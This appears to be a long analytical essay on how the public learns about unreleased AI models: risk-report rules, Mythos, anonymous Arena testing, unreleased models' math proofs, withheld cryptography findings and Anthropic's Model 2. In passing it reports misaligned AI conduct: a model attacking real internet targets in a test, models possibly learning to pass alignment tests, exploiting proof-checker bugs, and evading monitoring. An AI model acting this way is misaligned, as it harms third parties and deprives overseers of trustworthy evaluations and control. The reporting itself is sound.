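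Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally. The report called Claude Opus 4.6 the company's most capable model and did not mention Mythos. An appendix about internal models adds that "none currently have capabilities beyond that of Claude Opus 4.6". Anyone who relied on the report would have believed, until the leak, that Anthropic had no model more capable than those it was selling.

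Whether the omission broke the rules depends on the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A risk report must cover every publicly deployed model. It must also cover internally deployed models "when we determine that these models could pose significant risks" that go "above and beyond those posed by our public models". At a minimum, this includes any model the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic determines between reports that it has such a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes the previous analysis. If it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publish a similar discussion with no grace period.

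Critics argue that Mythos belonged in the February report. By the time staff got access, Anthropic had seen enough in training to order its first 24-hour review. The policy covers the risk that a model might sabotage the company that uses it. This can happen on the first day of internal use, so it makes little sense to decide later whether the risk is significant. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, rated this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which the critics consider a risk above and beyond those of the public models.

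On another reading, Anthropic broke no rule. The policy covers an internal model only once the company has determined that it could pose significant risks, and Anthropic says it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. A risk can increase and still not be significant. The statement about Opus 4.6 may also have been accurate when Anthropic wrote it, because the appendix lists models the company "serves" and staff could not yet use Mythos. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it released the report or gave staff access to the model first that day. If Anthropic had wanted to keep Mythos out of the report through timing, it could have removed all doubt by giving staff access a day later.

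The 30-day rule raises a similar problem. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic met the deadline, because the policy did not say when the company had to determine whether Mythos fell within the rule. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on an online forum, sets out the dates. If Anthropic determined on 24 February that the rule covered Mythos, the discussion was due on 25 or 26 March, depending on how one counts, and was about 12 days late. If the company reached that conclusion on or after about 8 March, or never reached it, it met the deadline. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which answered that there was a strong case that the rule covered Mythos, but the author called the matter unclear.

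The post makes a stronger case about the early customers. In the system card, Anthropic cited the rule on newly released models as a reason for publishing its risk discussion, which suggests that it regarded Project Glasswing as a public deployment. But some of the same partners, including companies whose software runs much of the internet, had already been using the model for weeks. It is hard to see why access for about 50 organisations should count as public when earlier access for some of them did not. One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, in which case neither release counted. On this view, Anthropic may have copied the passage from an earlier card or written it when it still planned a general release. Another commenter rejected this defence, writing that a company should stop making ambiguous commitments if it does not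 want to be held to ones it never meant.

Anthropic probably kept to the letter of its policy in February, if only because the policy left so much to its own judgement. Its handling of the early customers is harder to defend, though the rule's key term was undefined. But a risk report is meant to tell outsiders what risks a company's models pose, and this one failed to do so. Its statement that no internal model surpassed Opus 4.6 was out of date on or about the day it appeared, and Anthropic did not correct it for six weeks, except by confirming what Fortune had found.

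Anthropic has since changed the rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, between the leak and the announcement. Under this version, Anthropic compares an internal model's risks with those of models "covered by a prior Risk Report" instead of those of the public models. Anthropic (2026) does not mention this change in its public log of revisions, which describes two other clarifications and smaller edits for style and clarity. The new wording made little difference to Mythos, because Opus 4.6 was both the best public model and the best one in the February report, though the timing looks suspicious.

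A later and more important revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, took effect on 8 July. Under it, each report describes the company's models as of a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. A report like February's could now leave out a model that staff had started using that morning, or even three weeks earlier, without any argument about the order of events. The company would still have 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the model's risks were significantly greater than those it had already analysed in public. Judging by Zvi's account of how Anthropic described Model 2 in August, the company has in practice become more open about such models.

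### Anonymous models on comparison sites

Companies sometimes expose an unreleased model partly on purpose. On Chatbot Arena, a website then run by the research group LMSYS, visitors ask two unnamed chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. In late April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there with no developer named. By 29 April users were comparing it with the best models on the market, and many suspected it was OpenAI's. Altman encouraged the suspicion by posting that he had a soft spot for gpt2, the name of an OpenAI model from 2019. LMSYS withdrew the chatbot the next day and explained that it let developers test unreleased models anonymously. About a week later "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" and "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site.

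OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May and began releasing it the same day. William Fedus, a researcher at the company, then confirmed that OpenAI had been testing a version of the model on the site as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". He confirmed only that name. The original "gpt2-chatbot" was very probably an earlier version of the same model. If so, the model was first widely noticed 14 days before its release.

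Visitors to the site could test the model but had to guess what it was. Some thought it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Its claim to come from OpenAI was weak evidence, because chatbots trained on ChatGPT's answers often say the same. With Mythos, the public knew the developer and the plan but could not try the model. Altman's hints also make it hard to call the episode an accident, as does the benefit to OpenAI, which got thousands of free comparisons and a good deal of publicity. A model's appearance on such a site shows that it worked by that date, but not how long the company had already had it.

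## Feats and incidents produced by unreleased models

Visitors to Chatbot Arena could try "gpt2-chatbot" but had to guess who had made it. When a company publishes an unreleased model's work, outsiders know whose model it is and can inspect the work, but they can't use the model. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaEvolve's procedure for multiplying matrices. Most of the best-documented cases since then are in mathematics, where a reader can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Incidents can also reveal that an unreleased model exists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) linked the July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to models from OpenAI. The incident revealed that OpenAI had a model it had not released.

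### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

On 19 July 2025, three days after the last exam of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students have four and a half hours on each of two days to write full proofs, worth up to seven points each. The model scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal that year. On 21 July, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a setting in which Google's model follows several lines of reasoning in parallel. Both models failed on the sixth problem.

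OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its model's proofs, while Google used the Olympiad's own coordinators. Both companies published the proofs, and no one has seriously disputed that they are correct. But the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used and whether people had helped. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a human team would also do much better if its leader could give the students extra time, let them work together and hand in only their best attempt.

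Alexander Wei, who led the work at OpenAI, wrote that the company did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. He warned readers not to confuse the model with GPT-5, which came out on 7 August. Google said it would give a version of its model to mathematicians and other trusted testers, and then to subscribers to its most expensive plan, AI Ultra.

Google offered Deep Think to those subscribers on 1 August, 11 days after its announcement, but they got a faster variant that reached only bronze-medal level in Google's own tests. Google gave the version that had won gold at the Olympiad to a small group of mathematicians.

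It is harder to say when a public OpenAI model reached gold-medal level, because that depends on how much help the model gets. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang of the University of California, Los Angeles, built a procedure in which a model drafts a proof, then repeatedly checks it for errors and revises it. GPT-5 solved five of the six problems with this procedure but earned only about 38% of the points without it, even when the researchers picked the best of 32 attempts. So a skilled user could get a gold-level result from a public OpenAI model within weeks of the announcement, but an ordinary subscriber could not.

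By March 2026 a public model needed no such help. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released that month, scored about 95% on the 2026 American olympiad, which has the same format. That was about eight months after the July announcement, consistent with Wei's forecast of "several months", though an earlier model may have reached this level sooner. It is unclear whether any of these products was the experimental model or whether OpenAI only reused its methods.

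### From contest problems to open ones

In 2026 companies began to publish solutions to problems that nobody had solved before. These solutions are better evidence of a model's ability than answers to contest problems, which the organisers already know, because a model cannot have copied a solution to an unsolved problem from its training data.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) noted that the public could not use the model. Around the end of July, OpenAI published solutions to ten more problems, which it credited to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". The programmer Simon Willison described the release in his blog post *Ten advances in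 mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). OpenAI had also written proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

On 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly while limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI released the model within days, roughly five weeks after the ten proofs. Users could then judge Astra's mathematical ability, although the released version may have differed from the one that found the proofs.

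By then OpenAI already had a better internal model. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the model's solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. The model proved that it can, and OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version. The company said the model was significantly more capable in mathematics than GPT-6 Astra, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

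In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, OpenAI gave an unusually exact start date for this model's training, 28 August, and wrote that the model had since resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The public heard of the model 11 days after its training began, so OpenAI can't have kept it quiet for longer than that. Eleven days is too short to pretrain a frontier model, so OpenAI probably meant a new round of post-training on a model it already had. Outsiders don't know how old that earlier model was.

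### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results, 372 by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's count (Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an "internal frontier model", and the phrase links to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so this was evidently the same model or a later version of it. The results included the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies, on the usual assumptions, that for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can achieve even a slightly better approximation than the standard one. They also included a way to multiply large whole numbers slightly faster than a limit that, by Aaronson's account, had stood since the 1960s.

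Some, but not all, of the 372 results came with Lean proofs. Almost nobody had understood any of the results when Aaronson wrote, a day after the release. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She used Astra to collect claims scattered over many pages. At that stage, the case for the proof rested on the Lean check rather than on any expert's judgement.

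OpenAI wrote that it was working "to responsibly release the model that produced these results". It has since released newer versions of Astra, but it is unclear whether any of them is the October model.

### November and December

On 6 November a small company, Physical Superintelligence (PSI), announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones when the input has a rare hidden pattern, as in factoring large numbers. Nobody knew whether they could also be exponentially faster on random inputs, which almost never have such a pattern. The theorem rules this out for yes-or-no questions when speed is measured by how many times the computer has to read the input. Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture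 proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he was pleased to be right. He also reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it, so confidence in this proof does not depend on the Lean check alone.

News of this unreleased model came from an outside user, PSI, which wrote that its research system ran "a non-public Anthropic model". According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), PSI did not name the model, and Anthropic did not answer Business Insider's request for comment. Without a name, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has since released it.

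Two weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that the number of primes up to any number stays close to the value given by a simple formula. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof covers a more general version and takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean. Alpöge had not yet written a conventional paper, because the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). He used a research version of Claude, though his statement mentioned only "working with Claude".

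On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture predicts the statistics of class groups, which number theorists use to study how factorisation into primes can fail. According to Radar Digital, a team of AI agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems. Gemini 4 is available to the public, and it is unknown how the internal version differs, so the proof is weaker evidence of a capability lead than OpenAI's direct statement that its September model was better than Astra.

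| Result | Published in 2026 | Model | How people checked it | Has the public got the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems | About 1 August | Internal version of Astra | Lean | Yes, as GPT-6 Astra, in early September |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 September | Internal OpenAI model, in training since 28 August | Lean | Not as far as is known |
| Unique Games and 371 others | 6 October | Apparently the same model | Lean for some | OpenAI plans to release it |
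| Aaronson-Ambainis | 6 November | Unnamed Anthropic model | Lean, then human experts | Impossible to tell |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Research version of Claude | Lean | Not as far as is known |
| One case of Cohen–Lenstra | 2 December | Internal version of Gemini 4 | Computer check of the main theorems | Gemini 4 yes, this version unclear |

### How much a proof proves

These results are the best evidence that AI companies have unreleased models far more capable than those the public had a year earlier. Anyone with a large enough computer can check a Lean proof, whereas Mills' sources could only tell a reporter that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers.

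Aaronson noted that Lean has had bugs that let people prove that 0 equals 1, and thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws, but he saw no sign that this was happening. No AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The more ordinary danger is that the formal statement differs subtly from the problem people care about. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), warned that human experts often have to check the wording of the theorem even when a computer has checked the proof. For famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, many people know exactly what the statement should be, so such a mistake would not last long.

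A Lean check also cannot show that a model found the proof, so readers have to rely on the company for that. There is little reason to doubt the company's claim, since no secret group of human mathematicians could have solved 372 hard problems in a few weeks or written out a quarter of a million pages.

The cost of a result is much less certain. OpenAI put the ten August proofs at under $2,000 each, at the prices it charged for an older model. The Navier–Stokes proof used as many as 10,000 agents at a time over about 88 hours and cost millions of dollars in computing. A month later, the average result in the October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful subscription service. All of these figures come from OpenAI, and none could be inferred from the proofs. The cost affects how widely a model can be used. A model that needs millions of dollars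 to solve a problem is a research instrument, but if it needs only three hours of a subscription, it could change mathematicians' jobs as soon as it goes on sale.

Companies also choose which results to publish. Willison noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Noam Brown, who had worked on o1, conceded that the company had tried other major problems without success (Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In September the company tried its new model on all six open Millennium Prize Problems and announced a solution to one. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Brown said. With the October release, OpenAI published statistics on the number of problems it had attempted and summaries of the model's reasoning on ten of them. These statistics are closer to a test score than a list of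 successes is, though the company still chose the problems.

### Human help

Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI said it had produced most of the October results by giving a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people contributed little beyond choosing the problem. PSI gave a similar account, in which models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean proof, and David Turturean, who had built the system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it. By contrast, Pagano guided Google's agents, and Alpöge, an accomplished mathematician, described the Riemann proof as joint work. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far either project would have got with a less expert partner, and future customers who use the same models without an expert may find them less impressive.

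The Navier–Stokes proof led to a bitter argument over whether news of other researchers' work had helped OpenAI. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had been working on closely related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to the timeline quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize Problems had been resolved, and launched its own attempt in response. Buckmaster says OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached the company.

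Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI later said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody had used specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster said he was making no accusation.

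Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour had some value. Hearing that somebody has solved a problem changes how mathematicians work on it and how a company decides whether to spend millions of dollars on it. The possible influence of the training data is harder to assess, because only OpenAI can investigate it. Neither point affects the proof's correctness, but both make it weaker evidence that the model could have solved the problem without outside help, which is what a reader of the announcement would most naturally conclude.

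### When the ability first appeared

A proof's publication date is only the latest date by which a model could have found it. The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture has the date 23 September in its title, 13 days before OpenAI released it, and other papers in the same batch carry dates up to 5 October. In the meantime, OpenAI was consulting an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish. Rumours spread, and three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own before the AI proof came out, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026). The delay was short and well meant, but it left some researchers unsure whether their work was already obsolete.

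Alpöge also seems to have delayed announcing his proof. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), he admitted that it was a "horrible" moment to announce it but said he could not bear to hold it back any longer. Anthropic had held its initial public offering the day before. Securities law restricts what a company can say around an offering, which may be why he waited. It is unclear from his remark whether he had waited for days or weeks.

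Competition can also determine when a company releases a result. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The two companies proved slightly different bounds, and Anthropic's was stronger. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI already had a proof and published it when its rival did, or found one within hours. In the first case the release date is little guide to when OpenAI's model became good enough to find the proof, while in the second it is almost exact.

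A published failure can help show what an unreleased model cannot do. On 10 August, Anthropic reported that an employee had told an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". The model failed, but it improved a related result, raising the proportion of certain numbers known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company did not expect these techniques to lead to a full proof. OpenAI's new model also failed to prove the hypothesis in early September. By October, AI had proved a weaker version of it.

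Anthropic therefore probably became able to prove the hypothesis during the 102 days between its August post and Alpöge's announcement. This is uncertain because the August version might have succeeded with a better prompt or a hundred times more computing power. Still, the estimate is narrower than the success alone would allow, because Anthropic also published its earlier failure, which companies rarely do.

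### The cryptography announcement

In all the cases described so far, companies published the result but withheld the model. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had found something important, but they withheld the result as well.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier discoveries. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic could name both targets because neither attack affected a system in use. Green pointed out that outsiders can easily check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. A modest speed-up like the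 one on AES takes experts much longer to confirm.

The public first heard about the December findings from governments. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies named no algorithm and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum methods are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics from the older methods.

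The timing confused people, because two days earlier Anthropic had published papers about a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum methods. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the secret discovery was separate, concerned algorithms in use, and was both "new" and "valid" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say who had made the discovery.

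Anthropic and OpenAI came forward on 5 December with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses "in recent months, while testing unreleased models", and that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

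"Recent months" could mean September or June, so outsiders cannot work out how long the models had been able to find these weaknesses before the public learned of the findings on 2 December. It is also unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, and how much human guidance was involved.

Readers have no proof to check, so they have to rely on the people who have seen one. Whitehouse's confirmation is valuable because his agency gains nothing from making Anthropic's models look powerful. It is not entirely independent, since the agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse also did not explain how anyone had validated it. The companies' behaviour is further evidence, because they are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and they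 would be unlikely to do that over a weakness they had exaggerated. But the British agency has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, which suggests that it expects the danger to develop slowly.

The severity of the weaknesses is the hardest thing to judge. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the American government had said whether the discoveries crack the affected algorithms completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them. Without details, people online spent a week speculating that banks and much of the internet would soon be vulnerable. Johnson took the joint statement to suggest that the companies' technology is not close to completely breaking any modern cryptography. That may be right, but the companies denied only an immediate threat to the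 public. Their wording would fit equally well with an attack that works in principle but needs more computing power than criminals can afford.

Anthropic and OpenAI used the statement to answer people who had argued for restricting American AI companies' research on cryptography. They said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that "American labs are not the only research labs". The argument serves the companies' interests, but it is also fair. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within a few months, a third may well do so, and keeping the method secret will then not protect anyone who has not yet switched.

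Secrecy was still the better choice here. Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which harms no one, a published attack on cryptography still in use would help criminals before defenders had finished replacing it. But secrecy also means that outsiders know less about these models than about any of the ones that proved theorems. They may be unable to see this ability for themselves even after the models go on sale, because both companies are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

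## Scheduled disclosure and outside testing of internal models

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to tell the public about the cryptographic weaknesses and how much to reveal. Companies now disclose some other information about unreleased models on a schedule. Anthropic has promised a risk report at least every six months, and California requires companies to send the state regular summaries of the dangers from models they use internally. In early 2026, four companies also let an outside group test their best internal models.

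### What Anthropic has promised to report

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) covered the state of risk in early summer 2025, drawing mostly on evidence up to 20 August. The February 2026 report, which did not mention Mythos, was the first under version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The second came out on 14 August 2026 and is 186 pages long.

Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model in the meantime. For each model a report covers, the company gives test results, describes its safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and review any decision since the last report to start using such a model internally.

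As in the Mythos case, a report has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks are significantly greater than those already reported. The only risks that count are misalignment, in which an AI acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and the automation of research. A model that stood out only for its skill at hacking or biology could therefore be left out of the reports as long as it remained internal.

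Cyberattacks are not among the policy's main threats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, pointed out that hacking had no chapter in the August report but accounted for more of the changes in it than any other topic, appearing in the misalignment rating, the section on monitoring and the lists of incidents. Anthropic would not have to report on the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses solely because of that ability.

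The timetable also leaves long gaps. If Anthropic started using a much stronger model in September, it could wait until mid-February 2027, six months after 14 August, to describe it. It would have to publish an analysis within 30 days only if it determined that the model was significantly riskier. The employees who spoke to Mills in November may have been talking about models that were in internal use but had not yet been described.

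### Model 2

Model 2, the internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, was not publicly known before the August report. Anthropic wrote that staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps on its own. According to Axios, the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks.

The report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so Model 2 was working by then and its quiet period lasted at least 30 days. It was probably longer, since staff need time to make heavy use of a new model. The waiting period has no planned end.

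Mythos Preview also went undisclosed for 30 days, until an accident revealed it. Model 2 became known because a report was due, which is a much better arrangement for outsiders. But Anthropic also knew in advance how long it could wait, and it used all 30 days that its policy allows between the date a report describes and the report's publication.

AI is developing fast enough that a one-month lag matters. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the report's coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5. The report therefore did not have to cover that model, and anyone reading it in August was reading about the models the company had in July.

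Anthropic may not have been required to mention Model 2. The policy allows it to add models voluntarily, and it considered this one "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, which does not sound like a significant increase in risk. If the disclosure was voluntary, it was generous, but a future report could omit a similar model without breaking any rule. Zvi had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind after reading this one, because Anthropic had revealed so much that it could have withheld.

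### Two measures of the same model

*国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article by 吕 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes two ways Anthropic compared Model 2 with its other models. The results look very different. One comparison used CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's own research and development. The other used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number for general ability.

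| Model | Who can use it | Score on research problems | General index, compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Staff and partners | 54.8% | Lower, by more than 1.5 points |
| Mythos 5 | Staff and partners; the public gets it as Fable 5, with safeguards | 50.3% | – |
| Model 2 | Staff | 62.8% | Higher, by about 1.5 points |

Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on the research problems, equivalent to about 56 more of the 449 problems if each counts equally. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85%. Model 2's gain was more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and 85%. On the general index, however, Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 was smaller than Mythos 5's lead over Mythos Preview.

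The two measures rank the older models differently. Mythos 5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the index but lower on the research problems. The difference on the research problems may be luck, because with 449 problems and one attempt at each, chance can move a score near 50% by four or five points in either direction, which is about the size of the gap between the two models. Chance is very unlikely to explain a lead of 12.5 points.

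The index can miss a real improvement when most of the tests are easy for the model. In the original version, by the research organisation Epoch AI, each model has a capability *C* and each test has a difficulty *D*. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Statisticians choose the values that best fit all the known scores. The formula gives an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the top. If *a* is 1, a model that gains one unit of capability goes from 50% to 73% on a test that matches its level, but only from 95% to 98% on a test that is easy for it. On easy tests, a large gain in capability therefore changes the scores very little, and small errors in the scores produce large errors in the index.

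Anthropic seems to have this problem, since it wrote in the report that its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities. 吕 adds that the figure of 1.5 points rests on limited data and has a wide margin of error, so the true difference could be much larger or close to zero.

The index also averages over many skills. Anthropic described Model 2 as better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others, and such a model can improve a lot on research problems while its average hardly changes. Zvi guessed that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic had not bothered to give it a broad set of skills, since it was meant for internal work. Zvi estimated that 1.5 points on the index is about a month's progress.

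That guess is plausible. Zvi also inferred that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes, because Anthropic had compared its improvement with the very large one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This reads too much into the comparison, which Anthropic made to explain that Model 2 had not improved as much.

Anthropic wrote the problems in the research test, and only Anthropic can run it. If the company trained Model 2 on similar work, which would make sense for a model it planned to use itself, the score would overstate the model's ability to do research elsewhere. The lead shrinks from 12.5 points to 8 when the comparison is with Mythos Preview. The larger figure is probably the better estimate of Anthropic's lead over the public in this kind of work, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 and its safeguards should seldom interfere with ordinary programming.

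Model 2 was most likely well ahead at the work Anthropic used it for and only slightly ahead in general, so a customer who wanted help with a legal contract was probably not missing much. But a lead in research is worth more to an AI company than a lead in most other fields, because it can help build the next model.

### Why Anthropic kept Model 2

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" and that Model 2 was one of them.

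Zvi thought Anthropic might be withholding the model because it considered it too dangerous to release or didn't want to help its competitors move faster, but he also allowed that the model might be specialised for internal tasks. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) gave worries about misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason, as if this were established.

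The OECD's version is probably a mistake. It comes from an AI-generated summary in its database of AI incidents, which seems to have combined two separate statements. Anthropic did raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* attributes this mainly to a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, without its usual safeguards, attacked real targets on the internet. Anthropic didn't withdraw Mythos 5 from its partners as a result, so the incident is a poor explanation for withholding a different model.

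Anthropic's explanation that the model was exploratory fits the uneven test results well. It fits the heavy use less well, because a model that staff rely on every day is no longer just an experiment. Perhaps one of the company's many exploratory versions turned out to be useful. That would explain why Anthropic trained the model, but not why Anthropic did not release it to customers afterwards. Possible reasons include danger, cost and the work of turning it into a product.

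吕 was more interested in why Anthropic disclosed the model at all. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its customers were beginning to compare its models with cheaper Chinese ones. 吕 thought Anthropic mentioned a stronger model and its risks to assure investors that it was still in the lead.

The disclosure may well have had that effect, but two things suggest it was not the main motive. Anthropic had published its previous report in February, so its policy required a new one by late August whatever its plans for the stock market. Admitting that Model 2 is powerful can also work as advertising, but the report contained things no company would want investors to read, including that nobody noticed the missing bioweapon filters for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* led with that failure.

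### Redactions and reviewers

The policy lets Anthropic remove material from the public version of a risk report to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from people who might misuse it, and protect individuals' privacy. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a short reason. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed some commercially sensitive text because, in its own judgement, the benefit to the public would not have justified revealing it.

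In August, Anthropic redacted the simplest ways to evade its internal monitoring to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* accepted this as reasonable but still counted it as a loss of transparency. It was more critical of the section on preventing theft of the company's models. Anthropic listed ten security controls in that section and removed its caveats about six without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell which four work as described. In the February report, Anthropic had removed an entire appendix, including its title.

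Readers can at least see where a report has been redacted. Zvi's good opinion of the August report assumed that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst information, and outsiders have no way to test this.

People who can read the full text provide some protection against a misleading public version. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and the rest of the regular staff get a version with few redactions. An employee who found the public version misleading could complain anonymously. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The August report includes a review by Claude. According to Zvi, the review raised the concern that Anthropic's models may have learned to do well on the company's alignment tests.

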